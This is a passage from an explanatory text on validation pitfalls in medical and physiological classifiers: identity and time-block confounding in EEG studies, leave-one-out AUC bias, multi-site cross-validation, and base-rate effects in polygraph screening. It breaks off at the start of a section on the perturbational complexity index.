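A gap between random and grouped folds does not by itself reveal how much comes from recognising people and how much from having too few people to train on. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, proposed a way to measure recognition directly, which amounts to running the coin-flip example on real recordings:

1. Keep each person's recordings together and shuffle the diagnoses among the people, so that all of one person's records might change from "Parkinson's" to "healthy".
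2. Train and test the classifier on the shuffled labels with the original random split, and note the AUC.
3. Repeat this many times, with a new shuffle each time.

Shuffling breaks any link between the recordings and the disease, but each person still has the same label in the training and test data. If the classifier cannot recognise people, the shuffled AUCs will centre on 0.5, and the further they lie above 0.5, the more recognition contributes. If the AUC for the true labels falls in the middle of the shuffled AUCs, there is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything about the disease.

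The team tried this on 20 simulated people whose data contained no effect of disease. A random split gave an AUC of 0.80, and a split by person gave 0.57. The median AUC with shuffled labels was 0.77, so recognizing individual people accounted for nearly all of the apparent success. The team also simulated Little's model, in which records are independent but averages differ between people. The random split gave an AUC of 0.89, again with no disease effect. Identity confounding can therefore occur in a diagnostic study even when records are independent.

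*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) applied the test to recordings that volunteers had made on their phones. For voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, the shuffled AUCs centred on 0.95. The AUC for the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled ones, so an AUC that looks excellent was no evidence that the classifier could detect the disease. In a finger-tapping task, the true AUC was higher than most of the shuffled ones, which suggests that the classifier had learned something about the disease as well as about the people. The shuffled AUCs fell as the number of people rose.

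Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that some classifiers learned too little when the data were split by person, as Little had predicted. But this alone cannot explain high AUCs for shuffled labels, because shuffling removes any pattern of disease that a classifier could fail to learn. Their test requires each person to have a single label, and it does not rule out the confound that Little described, since a classifier that detects age would also do better on the true labels than on shuffled ones. The phone study, however, used only men and matched patients and controls by age.

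### Neural networks and clinical EEG

*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) tested two neural networks that other teams had designed and evaluated with random folds. One had to use two-second segments of EEG to distinguish 49 patients with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease from 49 people who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment. The other had to detect epileptic seizures in 1.5-second segments from 14 patients. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) made the same comparison with a simpler classifier on two public data sets, one of children with and without attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and one of adults with and without Parkinson's disease.

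| Study | Task | People | Random split | Split by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's disease | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Seizures | 14 | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Aggul | ADHD | 121 | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Aggul | Parkinson's disease | 149 | 92.0% | 56.2% |

The figures for Aggul are balanced accuracies, because two thirds of the adults had Parkinson's disease. The AUC fell just as far, from 0.996 to 0.663 for ADHD and from 0.994 to 0.675 for Parkinson's disease. The seizure detector's performance fell less because each patient contributed segments both with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient was not enough to determine the label.

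EEG may still contain information about Alzheimer's disease despite the accuracy of 53 percent. Brookshire and colleagues used a published network without adjusting it, and a better one might find that information. If their network had succeeded, they would also have had to check for other confounds, such as age, because their patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group.

EEG recordings still provide some information about ADHD when the folds are grouped by person. Aggul's best neural network reached a balanced accuracy of 73 percent on children it had not been trained on. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, a separate study of the same 121 children, reports 72.7 percent accuracy for a compact network. Older methods in that study lost more than 24 percentage points when the researchers split the data by person instead of by segment.

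These figures are imprecise because they come from only 121 children. Aggul had 15,014 segments of the children's EEG, but the confidence interval for the best network's AUC ran from 0.65 to 0.83.

The mistake is common in this field. Brookshire and colleagues examined 63 papers that used deep learning to identify disorders from EEG, and only 17 clearly kept each person's segments together in either the training set or the test set. In *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, a systematic review, only eight studies (22 percent) reported doing so.

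### Accuracy varies from person to person

Splitting by person also shows how unevenly a classifier works. Wrobel, Wojcik and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Classification of Hypnotic Susceptibility Using Two-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks*, recorded EEG from 62 young men. Thirty listened to a guided relaxation exercise, and 32 had to recall lists such as European capitals. Despite its title, the study did not measure hypnotic susceptibility, and each man was labelled by the task he had been given.

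The researchers trained separate networks on 10-second windows from different regions of the scalp. With random splits, the back of the head looked most informative, with accuracy above 67 percent in 112 of 124 windows. They then retested the best window for each region, leaving out one man at a time. Accuracy at the back of the head fell to 45 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy was highest in the frontal region, averaging 65 percent.

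The standard deviation between the men around that average was 30 percentage points. Each window supplied about 50 snippets per man, each lasting a fifth of a second. If errors on those snippets were independent, and the network worked equally well on everyone, the standard deviation would be only about 7 points. The network must therefore have worked much better on some men than on others. Combining ten windows raised the best average to 74 percent, in the prefrontal region, but the standard deviation there was still 36 points. A clinician using such a test would not know whether it works on a particular patient.

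Treating the 62 results as independent gives a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 72 percent for the frontal average. That range may be optimistic, because Wrobel and colleagues chose the windows by their performance in the earlier random splits, which included data from all 62 men.

### Calculating an AUC when each person has one label

Leaving out one person at a time means a single fold has no AUC, because the AUC compares the scores of ill and healthy people and the test fold contains only one person. Researchers usually get around this by pooling the scores of all the left-out people and calculating one AUC from them, as Wrobel and colleagues did.

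Pooling can bias the result because it compares scores from different classifiers. Suppose ten people are ill, ten are well and the recordings contain no information about illness. A sensible classifier gives everyone the same score, the share of ill people in its training data. When an ill person is left out, 9 of the remaining 19 people are ill, so that person's score is 0.47. When a healthy person is left out, 10 of the 19 are ill, so that person's score is 0.53. Every healthy person therefore scores higher than every ill person, and the pooled AUC is 0 when it should be 0.5.

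Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) prove in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that leaving out one case always creates this negative correlation between the case's label and the average label in its training data. Classifiers' predictions tend towards that average, so the bias usually makes results look worse. The drop to exactly 0 is an extreme case, because real classifiers also respond to the recordings. Wrobel and colleagues reported a pooled AUC of 0.43 for the back of the head, and pooling could have caused some of the shortfall from 0.5.

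One alternative is to put several people with each label in every fold, calculate an AUC within each fold and average the results. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes that this avoids the bias caused by pooling but gives unstable estimates when the data set is small. For one of Aggul's networks on the Parkinson's data, averaging across eight folds gave an AUC of 0.730, while pooling gave 0.694.

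Leave-pair-out cross-validation avoids both comparing scores from different classifiers and relying on small folds. The researcher leaves out one ill person and one healthy person, trains a classifier on everyone else and checks which of the two scores higher. The AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly. In the example above, 9 of the remaining 18 people are ill whichever pair is left out, so both people in the pair score 0.5. Every pair is a tie, and the AUC is 0.5, as it should be. This method takes more computing, because ten ill and ten healthy people make 100 pairs, each of which needs its own classifier.

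### Hospitals and the choice of group

A classifier can recognise hospitals from their recordings, just as it can recognise people. If one hospital treats mostly patients with a disease, another treats mostly people without it, and their EEG machines leave different traces in the signal, a classifier could predict the diagnosis from the machine. Grouping folds by person would not expose this, because other patients from both hospitals would still be in the training data.

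Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, studied the problem with 103,438 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. A network trained to identify the source of a recording was right 96.9 percent of the time, whereas always guessing the largest source would have been right 42.4 percent of the time.

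The team then trained four kinds of classifier to diagnose heart conditions on four of the sources and kept the fifth to represent a new hospital. Random folds within the four sources overestimated the AUC at the fifth by 0.11 for one neural network and by 0.04 to 0.07 for the other classifiers. When each fold was a whole source, the average error was between −0.03 and 0.004. For three of the four classifiers, these estimates varied more than those from random folds, as expected with only four sources to leave out.

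Test data should differ from the training data in the same way that future cases will. If several hospitals are developing a test for their own use, their future patients will come from the same hospitals, so random folds of patients are appropriate. Leinonen and colleagues therefore do not conclude that researchers should always leave out whole hospitals.

| The test is meant for | The test data should contain |
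|---|---|
| New patients at the same hospitals | People absent from the training data |
| Patients at other hospitals | Hospitals absent from the training data |
| The same patient in future | Recordings made after the training data |

The rule also applies to groups other than people and hospitals, such as blocks of time within one person's recording or types of lie told by a language model. Random folds are wrong even for a test that follows a single patient over time. As Saeb's team points out, they let the classifier use the patient's later condition to "predict" an earlier one.

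With data from only two or three hospitals, leaving one out removes so much variety from the training data that the accuracy estimate may be too pessimistic. With data from only one, no choice of folds can show how the test would perform elsewhere, so the researcher can report its accuracy only for new patients at that hospital.

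## Decoding what a person sees from EEG: folds grouped by time block

A classifier can also distinguish EEG signals by when they were recorded. Signals from the same half-minute resemble one another more than signals recorded ten minutes apart, even if the person is doing the same thing throughout. If a researcher collects all the examples of one label in a single stretch of time, a classifier can predict the label from the recording time.

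This problem is central to a dispute about whether EEG can reveal what kind of object a person is looking at. The experimenter chooses each picture, so nobody doubts the labels, except where a volunteer may have looked away. The two sides disagree about how to collect the recordings and divide them into training and test data.

### One block for each kind of object

In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues recorded EEG from 128 electrodes while six volunteers viewed 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes such as pandas, pizzas and pianos. The 50 photographs in a class appeared one after another for half a second each, forming a 25-second block, and then the screen went black for ten seconds. Each volunteer saw each class in only one block.

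Spampinato and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the class from less than half a second of EEG. It was right for 82.9 percent of the test recordings, whereas guessing among the 40 classes would be right 2.5 percent of the time. (With so many classes, researchers usually report accuracy instead of an AUC.) The best earlier result they cite was 29 percent with 12 classes, and the same method reached only 13 percent on their data.

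They used 80 percent of the photographs for training, 10 percent for choosing between networks and 10 percent for the final test. They kept all six volunteers' responses to a photograph in the same set, so the network could not classify a test response by matching it to a training response to the same photograph. But photographs from each block went into all three sets. On average, 40 of a block's 50 photographs were in the training set, so about 96 percent of test photographs came directly before or after a training photograph of the same class.

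### How drift marks a block

EEG voltages drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the pictures, such as changes in the skin under the electrodes. Suppose the voltage at one electrode rises by 1 microvolt per block, from 1 in the first block to 40 in the last, and pandas appear in block 12. A classifier can learn that 12 microvolts means "panda". It will then correctly label the test pandas from that block without using the brain's response to them. If the same person sees a panda in another session when the voltage is 30, the classifier will label it as whatever class was in block 30.

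Real drift is less regular, but many electrodes drifting in different ways can give each block a recognisable pattern. Drift can also affect tests in which unresponsive patients are asked to follow commands in blocks.

The usual remedy is to group the folds by block, but that is not possible within one person's recordings in this dataset, because each volunteer saw pandas in a single block. If that block is left out, the only panda recordings left for training come from other people.

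### The reanalysis

Li, Johansen and colleagues at Purdue University examined the original data and made new recordings. In *Training on the test set?* (2018), they ran the published program on the published data and got an accuracy of 93.7 percent. When they gave the network only one millisecond of EEG, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen, accuracy was still 92.9 percent. The brain's response to a picture changes over several tenths of a second, so a single random instant should reveal little about it, whereas slow drift is almost the same at every instant in a block.

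Next they left out one volunteer at a time. Accuracy fell to between 1.8 and 4.2 percent, depending on the classifier, the number of electrodes and the length of the recording used. If a classifier tends to give a whole block the same label, this test amounts to 240 guesses, and luck alone would typically shift accuracy by about a percentage point. The result is therefore close to chance. This could be because the training and test data no longer share blocks, or because the classifier was not trained on the brain it is tested on.

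To separate these explanations, the team recorded a new volunteer who saw the same photographs at the same pace, once in blocks of a single class and once in random order. The random session also had 40 blocks of 50 photographs, but each block mixed classes. The team trained and tested on this one person's data, so differences between people could not affect the result.

They then reanalysed the random session with deliberately wrong labels, giving every picture in a block the same label and each block a different one. These labels contain no information about the pictures, so a classifier that relies on visual responses should do no better than chance, while one that relies on time should succeed. The control works like the coin-flip diagnoses used to expose identity confounding, with blocks in place of people.

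The table gives the results for a linear classifier and a small neural network. "Filtered" means the team had removed activity slower than 14 cycles a second, which includes the slow drift in voltage.

| Picture order | Labels | Linear, unfiltered | Linear, filtered | Network, unfiltered | Network, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class per block | True class | 100% | 4.5% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
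| Random | True class | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random | Block only | 100% | 2.7% | 95.4% | 47.7% |

On unfiltered EEG, the linear classifier identified the block perfectly even when the pictures in it had nothing in common. When the pictures appeared in random order with their true labels, none of the five classifiers exceeded 3.4 percent accuracy.

The 2017 paper described a filter that would have removed the slow drift, but the team behind it later told Li and colleagues that they had not applied it. When the Purdue team filtered the original data, the original network's accuracy fell from about 93 to 32 percent. Filtering does not solve the whole problem, since the small network still identified the block 47.7 percent of the time after filtering. One possible reason is that the strength of fast activity can also change slowly, for example as a volunteer's jaw tenses, and a filter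 that removes slow voltages does not remove such changes.

The journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, reports recordings from six volunteers. One volunteer completed the block session three times, twice with the classes in the same order and once in a different order. The team could therefore train a classifier on one session and test it on different blocks from the same person.

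Accuracy fell to chance when the class order differed between sessions. With the same order, accuracy on unfiltered data was much lower than within a session but still above chance, which suggests that drift follows a partly similar course each time. Testing on a left-out session is therefore not enough to rule out the effect of drift if the classes come in the same order in every session. This is the most direct test of the block explanation, although it included only one person.

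### The reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, accept that drift in unfiltered data inflated the original 83 percent accuracy, but deny that it explains most of the accuracy that remains after filtering. On the filtered 2017 data, their newest network reached 48.8 percent using activity between 55 and 95 cycles a second, and the original network reached 21.8 percent. They argue that such fast activity is unlikely to carry information about slow drift.

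That argument does not rule out slow changes in the strength of fast activity, much of which can come from muscle. The team also kept the 2017 split, so the training and test data still shared blocks. The 48.8 percent figure therefore does not show how much the network learned from the pictures, and the case for it depends on separate estimates of drift's effect.

One estimate of how much the networks relied on recording time came from the ten seconds of black screen between blocks. A network that detects when EEG was recorded should label these segments with the class shown just before or just after. The networks did so for 3.8 to 9.1 percent of the segments, when chance was 5 percent, which is some evidence against a large effect of recording time. But the networks had trained only on EEG recorded while people looked at pictures, and the change to a black screen could have disrupted their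 ability to detect recording time.

Palazzo and colleagues also repeated the random-order experiment with six volunteers, using half as many pictures. In their two main frequency ranges, accuracy on labels that tracked only the block was between 5 and 11 percent. With the filter the Purdue team used, accuracy reached 15.8 percent when they trained on all six volunteers together and averaged 19.6 percent when they trained a separate network for each. Separate networks for the six Purdue volunteers averaged 53.3 percent.

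That Purdue average almost equals the 53.4 percent that the same network achieved when each block contained one class. The match is partly luck, because individual volunteers' results on block-only labels ranged from 19 to 84 percent. In the Catania team's own data, their newest network did much better on real blocks (40.5 percent) than on block-only labels (15.8 percent). The team attributes the difference to the pictures, but the two figures come from different recording sessions with different numbers of pictures, so the difference does not cleanly measure what the network learned from the pictures.

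### Why the two laboratories found different amounts of drift

Palazzo and colleagues blame the length of the Purdue sessions. Their 2017 volunteers rested after every ten classes, about every four to six minutes, while the Purdue recordings ran for more than 23 minutes. People's attention to a dull task can begin to fade within about eight minutes, and an inattentive volunteer's EEG may contain little besides drift.

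In support, they compare how far accuracy exceeded chance in four experiments that contained no useful information about picture class. The excess was 4 percentage points in 4-minute sessions, 17 in 11-minute sessions, 50 in 23-minute sessions and 62 in 28-minute sessions. The trend fits their explanation, but the shortest sessions used blank screens, the longest used video clips, and the 50- and 62-point results came from the other laboratory. A longer recording also gives the signal more time to drift, even if the volunteer pays attention throughout.

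Their other explanation is that the Purdue team trained a separate classifier for each person. Drift differs between people, so training on everyone together should make a network rely on patterns they share. To test this, they deliberately filtered their data in the wrong direction, across electrodes instead of time, which created an artificial pattern over time. Training on everyone together cut the Purdue network's accuracy on the block data from 66.8 to 8.7 percent, but raised the accuracy of their own newest network from 80.3 to 91.6 percent. A network that can tell people apart may learn a different pattern for each of them, so pooling everyone's data is not a dependable safeguard.

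### Whether random order hides the signal

Neither laboratory could identify the pictures from EEG when they appeared in random order every half-second, but the two laboratories disagree about why. When Palazzo and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy with true labels was between 2.1 and 3.0 percent.

The Purdue team concluded that identifying 40 classes from EEG was far beyond the methods of the time. Palazzo and colleagues argue that the team's experiment suppressed the signal. The brain may still be processing one picture when the next appears, so the responses overlap. Someone who sees 50 dogs in a row will notice that they are all dogs, but may not think about each picture's category when different categories appear in rapid succession. The Purdue team also did not report tracking the volunteers' eyes, so they could not confirm that people were looking at the screen.

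These objections could explain a failure to decode pictures shown in random order, but they do not show that the success with blocks was valid. When each class appears in only one block, a classifier may be detecting a sustained thought about dogs or simply the time at which the dogs appeared. To tell which, researchers would need to show each class in several blocks, vary the order and hold out whole blocks. The closest experiment to this used the Purdue volunteer who saw the classes in two different orders, and there the classifiers performed at chance.

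### A larger experiment with random order

The Purdue team later addressed some of the objections. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020) recorded one man looking at 40,000 photographs over ten sessions, with 1,000 from each of 40 classes. He had found it difficult and tedious to pay attention during a pilot at the old pace, which supports part of the criticism. In the main experiment they therefore showed each picture for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank.

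Every run of 400 pictures contained ten from each class in random order. A classifier could therefore learn almost nothing about a picture's class from when it was shown, so the team could safely use random folds. The best of five classifiers was right 5.1 percent of the time, about twice the chance level of 2.5 percent. With 40,000 pictures, luck would rarely move the result by more than 0.2 percentage points, so the EEG contained some information about the class. The original type of network was right only 2.2 percent of the time.

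The slower pace reduces overlap between responses, and the average EEG showed a clear response to the pictures in all 100 runs. But each run still lasted 20 minutes, so the man's attention may have faded. The gains in accuracy shrank as the team added data, which Ahmed and colleagues take as a sign of strong limits on decoding what a person sees from EEG. However, they used only the first half-second of each response and did not remove the effects of blinks or facial muscles. Better processing might raise accuracy, so 5.1 percent is not an estimate of the highest accuracy that EEG allows.

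The dispute continued over the newer Catania network. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, in *Confounds in the Data*, argue that it does not fix the problem, because it uses the same block recordings. Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023), in *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs*, retested the network on a large new dataset without the confound and concluded that the method was still ineffective.

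It is harder to establish how many other studies have the same fault. Li and colleagues examined 122 papers that classified EEG and judged that about a third had the problem, about a third avoided it, and the rest gave too little detail to tell. Palazzo and colleagues object that the review does not identify the papers in each group, so other researchers cannot check the judgements.

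## The polygraph: a high AUC in a population with few liars

In the picture experiments, the researchers knew the right answers because they had chosen the pictures. Researchers who study lying can be equally sure of the right answers only in the laboratory, where they can tell volunteers to lie. In a criminal investigation or a security check, investigators have to find out who lied, and the polygraph result often influences their conclusion. Even a polygraph test with a high AUC can produce mostly false alarms when few of the people who take it are lying.

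### How examiners score a polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises with sweating. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) describes the comparison question test, the most common polygraph format in criminal investigations. The examiner asks relevant questions about the matter under investigation, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", and comparison questions about small misdeeds that most people have committed, such as stealing something minor from work. In theory, an innocent person worries more about the comparison questions and a guilty person more about the relevant ones.

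The examiner scores each pair of questions on each bodily measure, from +3 for a much stronger reaction to the comparison question to −3 for a much stronger reaction to the relevant one. A high total counts as truthful, a low total as deceptive, and anything in between as inconclusive.

The cut-offs are a policy choice, and examiners can differ widely in how they judge the same recordings. The National Research Council cites a mock-crime experiment in which Szucko and Kleinmuntz (1981) had six experienced interpreters rate 30 recordings on an eight-category scale of confidence in guilt. With the same cut-off applied to every interpreter's ratings, the share of innocent people classed as guilty ranged from 27 percent for one interpreter to 76 percent for another.

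Fear of a false accusation can cause the same bodily reactions as fear of detection, so the readings of truthful and deceptive people overlap. The council concluded that better equipment and scoring would improve accuracy only modestly, because the reactions themselves are ambiguous.

### What the review found

The council examined 194 studies of polygraph accuracy. Only 57 gave enough data to calculate accuracy and met the council's minimum standards, which included independent evidence of who had lied. The council summarised each of the 57 with its AUC, which it called an "accuracy index".

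| | Laboratory studies | Field studies |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets | 52 | 7 |
| Polygraph tests | 3,099 | 582 |
| Median AUC | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Spread of AUCs | Middle half from 0.81 to 0.91 | All from 0.711 to 0.999 |

Most of the studies reported only whether each result was deceptive, inconclusive or truthful. The council treated these as a score with three levels, which gives two points on the ROC curve. This has an advantage over the percentage of correct decisions, which examiners can raise by calling difficult cases inconclusive and leaving them out. In nine government data sets, the share of inconclusive results ranged from zero to 50 percent.

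At a false positive rate of about 10 percent, sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 percent across the studies. Some of this variation was random, since the median laboratory data set had only 48 people, but the National Research Council judged the differences too large for chance alone and could not explain the rest. It concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident perform well above chance, though well below perfection, at least on people not trained to beat them.

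### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To see how such a test would perform in security screening, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed that the test had an AUC of 0.90, higher than it expected of a polygraph in practice, and that the scores of spies and non-spies followed normal curves with equal spread.

If the agency sets its threshold to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. A threshold that fails fewer people cuts that number to 39 but catches only two spies, so the other eight keep their jobs.

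The share of positive results that are true is called the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the sensitivity s, the false positive rate f and the base rate θ. Among everyone tested, a share sθ are liars who fail, and a share f(1 − θ) are truthful people who fail. Therefore

PPV = sθ / (sθ + f(1 − θ))

At the first threshold, s is 0.8, f is 0.16 and θ is 0.001. The formula gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or 0.5 percent, so one in 200 employees who fail is a spy.

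The same calculation is easier with odds. A failed test multiplies the odds that a person is lying by s/f, which is 5 at this threshold. Among the employees, the odds rise from 1:999 to 5:999. If half of a group of criminal suspects are guilty, the odds rise from 1:1 to 5:1, a PPV of 83 percent. The council's figures for three thresholds give the following results.

| Sensitivity | Spies caught (of 10) | Loyal employees who fail (of 9,990) | PPV among employees | PPV among suspects, half of them guilty |
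|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 83% |
| 50% | 5 | 340 | 1.4% | 94% |
| 20% | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 98% |

The AUC is 0.90 throughout the table because it compares one liar with one truthful person, however rare liars are. If the agency hired another 90,000 loyal people with the same distribution of scores, the ROC curve would not change, but the PPV at the first threshold would fall from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent.

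Overall accuracy is misleading here, as in other populations where one group is rare. Among the employees, it is 84 percent at the threshold that catches eight spies and 99.5 percent at the threshold that catches only two.

A useful screening test would have to be far more accurate. Suppose it still caught eight of the ten spies. For spies to make up half of the employees who fail the test, its false positive rate could be no higher than 0.08 percent. Under the same normal curves, that requires an AUC of about 0.998. An agency that screens for something rare therefore learns more from a test's sensitivity at a very low false positive rate than from its AUC.

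The polygraph's AUC is probably below even 0.90. According to *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the review, at an AUC of 0.80 a threshold that catches 80 percent of spies would produce about 450 false alarms for each spy caught, more than twice as many as at 0.90.

Doctors also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients with a positive result. The council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. It advised agencies that screen with the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

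### Confessions as labels

Field studies need to establish who was lying, and most rely on confessions, either from the person who took the test or from someone else. Police question people more aggressively after they fail the test, and those people may see less point in denying guilt. Liars who pass seldom confess, so they tend to be left out of the study.

The National Research Council illustrates the effect with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the polygraph and 100 pass, a sensitivity of 67 percent. If 30 percent of those who fail confess, but only 10 percent of those who pass, the study will contain 60 confessed liars who failed and 10 who passed. It will exclude the 230 guilty suspects who did not confess, so the polygraph's sensitivity will appear to be 60 out of 70, or 86 percent.

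In an extreme case, this selection could make a worthless test look perfect. Suppose a burglary has two suspects, one of them guilty, and the examiner decides each test result by tossing a coin. He tests the suspects one at a time, stops when one fails and interrogates that person. Suppose also that a guilty suspect always confesses under interrogation and an innocent one never does. If the innocent suspect fails, nobody confesses, and the case stays out of the study. In every case with a confession, the guilty suspect failed and the innocent one either passed or never took the test. Researchers who used these confessions as labels would therefore find no errors and report an AUC of 1.

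Real field studies are less biased than this. Other evidence later exposes some liars who passed the test, and the council left out studies with no independent evidence of the truth. But the studies it kept are still biased, and the size of the bias is unknown because nobody can count the liars who were never caught.

Confessions can also be false. Undark's *Polygraphs Aren't Very Accurate. Are There Better Options?* (2026) describes work by the psychologists Ben Denkinger and William Iacono on 56 people who took a polygraph during interrogation, confessed falsely and were later exonerated. Examiners reached definite verdicts in 36 of the cases, and only eight were correct. These cases cannot show how often innocent people fail, because all 56 had confessed. But a field study that treated the confessions as true would have counted the 28 wrong verdicts as successes and the eight correct ones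 as errors.

In security screening, agencies may not agree on what counts as a lie. Of the first 2,000 people tested in a US Department of Energy programme, 85 reacted strongly to the relevant questions, and all 85 then admitted minor security breaches. The programme's stated aim was to find serious breaches, and by that standard all 85 were false positives unless they were hiding something worse. Some officials took the admissions as proof that the test was highly accurate. But if minor breaches count, the department would also have needed to question the people who passed as closely as it questioned the 85, because almost everyone with a security clearance is said to have committed one.

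### Laboratory lies and real ones

Laboratory studies avoid these problems. Researchers typically have some volunteers commit a mock crime, such as a staged theft, and deny it during the test. The researchers know who is lying, but the lies differ from those that police and security agencies want to detect. The volunteers are mostly students, military trainees or other people who are easy to recruit. They lie about one recent, well-defined act, they have the researchers' permission, and little happens to them if they fail.

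It is unclear which way the low stakes bias the results. Real suspects have more to fear from the relevant questions than volunteers do, which could make guilty suspects' lies easier to detect but could also cause more false positives among innocent suspects. Only one of the laboratory studies of specific incidents had stakes that mattered to the participants' lives outside the experiment, and it was too small to settle the question.

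The council expected accuracy to be lower in practice, mainly because medical tests rarely perform as well in general use as in their first evaluations. Those evaluations tend to use clear-cut cases, skilled staff and well-maintained equipment.

Screening differs even more from these experiments. An employee asked whether she has ever given classified information to an unauthorised person may answer "no" without knowing whether that is true, because she remembers a trivial incident and is unsure whether it counts. Testing employees instead of suspects would therefore probably lower the AUC as well as the PPV.

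### The case for the polygraph

Defenders of the polygraph can point to investigations in which the base rate of guilt is high. The National Research Council calculated that even with an AUC of 0.80, at a threshold that catches half of the guilty, failing the test raises a suspect's chance of being guilty from 50 percent to 81 percent. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who fails the same test has only a 0.4 percent chance of being guilty. The council accepted that the polygraph has some value in investigating specific incidents, and it criticized screening most strongly.

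In *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) combined 138 data sets, 59 of which appeared after the council had finished collecting studies. They measured accuracy by the correlation between actual guilt and the test's three possible results. The correlation was 0.69 overall, which converts to an AUC of 0.91. It was 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in field studies. They conclude that the polygraph works in much the same way in both settings, and that experiments with nothing at stake underestimate its accuracy.

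The higher figure for field studies is weak evidence, because selecting cases by confession would produce the same pattern. Honts and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that almost all the field studies took their labels from confessions. Accuracy rose with the stakes across all the studies, but every study with real stakes was a field study. Among the experiments, offering a reward made no significant difference to accuracy.

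Their best answer to the confession problem is two field studies that tested people in pairs and calculated who was guilty. The correlations were 0.72 and 0.80, no lower than in other field research. This suggests that confessions may not account for all of the polygraph's apparent accuracy, but there are only two such studies, and researchers disagree about the method.

In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the research since the council's report and concluded the opposite, that the error rate in practice is still unknown. Undark cites Iacono's estimates that the polygraph correctly identifies 75 percent of guilty people but only about 57 percent of truthful ones. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal spread, those rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.73.

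This disagreement matters for criminal cases but hardly affects the argument against screening. In the 11 studies that Honts and colleagues chose as typical, examiners classified about 82 percent of guilty people and 17 percent of innocent people as deceptive, counting inconclusive results in the totals. These rates are almost the same as those in the council's spy example, and at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 they also give a PPV of about 0.5 percent.

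Honts and colleagues also criticise how some agencies use the test. According to court testimony, the FBI treats inconclusive results as signs of deception to miss as few liars as possible. Honts had earlier calculated from government data that under this policy 83 percent of innocent people who take the test would face interrogation.

Another argument for screening is that it deters spies and prompts confessions, whether or not the test is accurate. Some evidence supports this. In one experiment the council describes, researchers gave students advance information about a classroom test and later asked whether they had received any. Among students connected to a fake lie detector, 13 of 20 admitted it, compared with 1 of 20 among the others.

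The council thought such benefits likely, although it found no direct research on deterrence. These benefits come from people's belief that the polygraph works, so a confession is not evidence that it can detect lies. The same belief can do harm if an agency relaxes its other precautions or trusts a spy because he passed.

### Recent use in the United States

US agencies still use the polygraph for screening and leak inquiries. *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (O'Neill, 2026) reports that in August 2026 investigators tested about 50 military officers and civilian employees of the Joint Staff over leaks to the press about the Iran war. If one of the 50 was responsible, a test with the error rates in the first row of the spy table would have an 80 percent chance of catching that person and would also fail about eight innocent colleagues. The PPV would be about 9 percent, even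 though the investigation concerned specific leaks. O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, writes that the polygraph's real power is getting people to confess.

The Pentagon is also trying to modernise the test. Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) reports that one project, which includes AI scoring algorithms and thermal cameras that detect changes in blood flow, costs $31 million according to budget documents. In a statement reported in October 2026, the agency responsible said its current research did not use generative AI or analyse faces or voices. The agency did not address other AI models that researchers had been developing to find signs of deception in language.

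In July, a Pentagon official said that the department's models were trained mainly on laboratory studies of volunteers. Testing a model on volunteers left out of its training would show how well it detects lies told by other volunteers. To learn how it performs on employees, the Pentagon would need recordings of employees and a way to find out, independently of the test result, which of them had lied.

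## The perturbational complexity index: a perfect score on a benchmark

Field studies of the polygraph depend on what suspects later admit. Consciousness researchers can similarly collect labels by waking people from sleep or anaesthesia and asking what they were experiencing. One measure, the perturbational complexity index, matched such reports without error in a benchmark of 150 people.

The index measures how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse. It rests on the idea that consciousness requires the parts of the brain to influence one another while each does something different. *Measuring states of pathological (un)consciousness* (Demertzi, Sitt and colleagues, 2017) explains that, in a conscious brain, a pulse should therefore set off a varied chain of activity across the cortex. If the parts no longer influence one another, the response stays close to the pulse. If they all behave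 alike, the response spreads but looks the same everywhere.

### From a magnetic pulse to one number

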